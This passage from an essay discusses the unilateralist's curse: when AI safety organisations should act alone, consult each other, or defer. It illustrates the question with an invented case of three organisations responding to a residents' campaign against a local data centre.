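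People seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better, even though others might have known more. Some held back for fear of being solely to blame, especially when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. This fear may apply more to the handful of funders able to pay for a national protest group than to the many activists who could block a door.

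An organisation that likes a plan should therefore ask why nobody else has tried it. Its decision matters only if all the others hold back, and if they have considered the plan and rejected it, that is evidence against it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring a higher estimate of a plan's value when more organisations could carry it out. In their example, an organisation should act only if its estimate is at least half a standard deviation above zero when one other could act, and at least a full standard deviation above zero when three others could.

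However, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that if every organisation holds back because the others have, their restraint is no evidence of what they think. In the post's model, perfectly rational agents would solve this by choosing at random whether to act. With 15 agents, each right 75% of the time, one who liked the plan should go ahead only about 15% of the time, but no board would accept deciding this way. Asking the others is much better than guessing what their silence means, since a majority vote among the same 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time if their errors were independent.

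Safety organisations probably don't make errors independently, since they read the same essays and often share a funder. A vote among them would be less reliable than the calculation implies, so an organisation should also ask people with different information, such as a legislator's aide or an organiser from another movement. It should ask for their views before revealing its own.

Consulting everyone about every decision would waste a lot of time. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, observes that institutions often catch individuals' mistakes. A chemist can recommend a promising drug despite possible side effects, because years of testing will follow. Private contact with a protest group is similar, since the organisation will have several chances to stop before its name appears on anything. Founding a group or signing a joint demand is harder to undo, so those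 are the steps to discuss with others first.

Consultation can also turn into a veto. If ten organisations that each judge correctly 90% of the time must all agree, they will block a good plan 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* applies it to reviewers who can each stop a publication. The post also raises the suspicion that people sometimes cite the curse to protect an interest group's power. AI safety is open to this abuse because organisations that depend on one large funder may treat its doubts as an order. One reader suggested letting the reviewers vote. An organisation could likewise agree to drop a plan if most of those it consults oppose it, and otherwise to answer the objections in writing and go ahead.

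*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to deference itself, because people who defied their peers have brought about much progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may well favour unilateralists, though they note that people might remember the successes better than the failures. The two people who held the first PauseAI UK protest might never have started if they had needed the safety field's consent. The post reasonably asks critics to name specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule. A colleague who invokes the curse should be able to say which official would stop listening, or which bill would lose votes.

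The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. When organisations have different aims, their disagreement may not be a mistake that a vote could correct.

### Three organisations and one data centre

In this invented case, a developer plans a data centre outside a small American town. About 300 residents want the county to ban data centres for two years. They worry about electricity bills and water, and the developer won't say who will use the building. Their protests have been lawful, their leaders come from both parties, and few of the residents have thought about extinction. Their leaflet contains one false figure about water. They have asked three safety organisations to send a speaker and sign their petition.

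Nothing rules out outreach to the residents. A ban in one county would have almost no effect on severe risks, and the false figure looks like a mistake.

The technical laboratory tests unreleased models for two AI companies to find out whether the models deceive their testers. The residents can't help with that. The laboratory mainly fears that a company will hesitate to give it access, which could happen however well the residents behave. It would therefore learn little from further scouting, and it would lose almost nothing by abstaining. It declines politely, suggests someone better placed to speak, and keeps watching.

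The policy institute wants a state law requiring audits of the most powerful models, and the local state senator sits on the committee that will consider it. The institute writes a short briefing on what data centres are for and what resources they use, and sends the same text to the residents, the county and the developer. It points out the water error privately. It doesn't sign the petition, because a ban wouldn't advance the audit law and could annoy legislators who want the construction jobs. Supplying facts gives the institute most of the benefit of engaging, which is that constituents describe it to the senator as a reliable source. It will review the arrangement after the county votes, and will withdraw if the residents list it as a supporter.

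The campaign group wants a treaty to pause frontier training, and needs members and public attention. It loses the most by staying silent, because 300 people who have just started organising will hear about AI from somebody else. It sends a speaker to the residents' rally, in its own name, to explain why it fears more powerful systems. It doesn't sign the petition either, because the petition doesn't ask for a treaty. Its main risk is message drift. A PauseAI organiser commenting on *Existential AI Safety Needs an Effective Social Movement* estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances. When someone raises data centres, PauseAI tries to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction. The invented group could do the same, and check after three months how many of its new members have attended an event that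 wasn't about the building.

Before the rally, the campaign group should phone the policy institute, whose bill might suffer if the senator confuses the two organisations. The institute can explain the problem but can't forbid the speech. The groups might agree to postpone the speech until after the committee's vote.

Suppose the residents discover that an AI company plans to train its most powerful models in the building. Stopping the project could now affect severe risks, so the campaign group might sign the petition after all. The institute could suggest a condition to the county, such as independent audits of the models trained there. If the company is one of the laboratory's two clients, the laboratory has even more reason to stay away.
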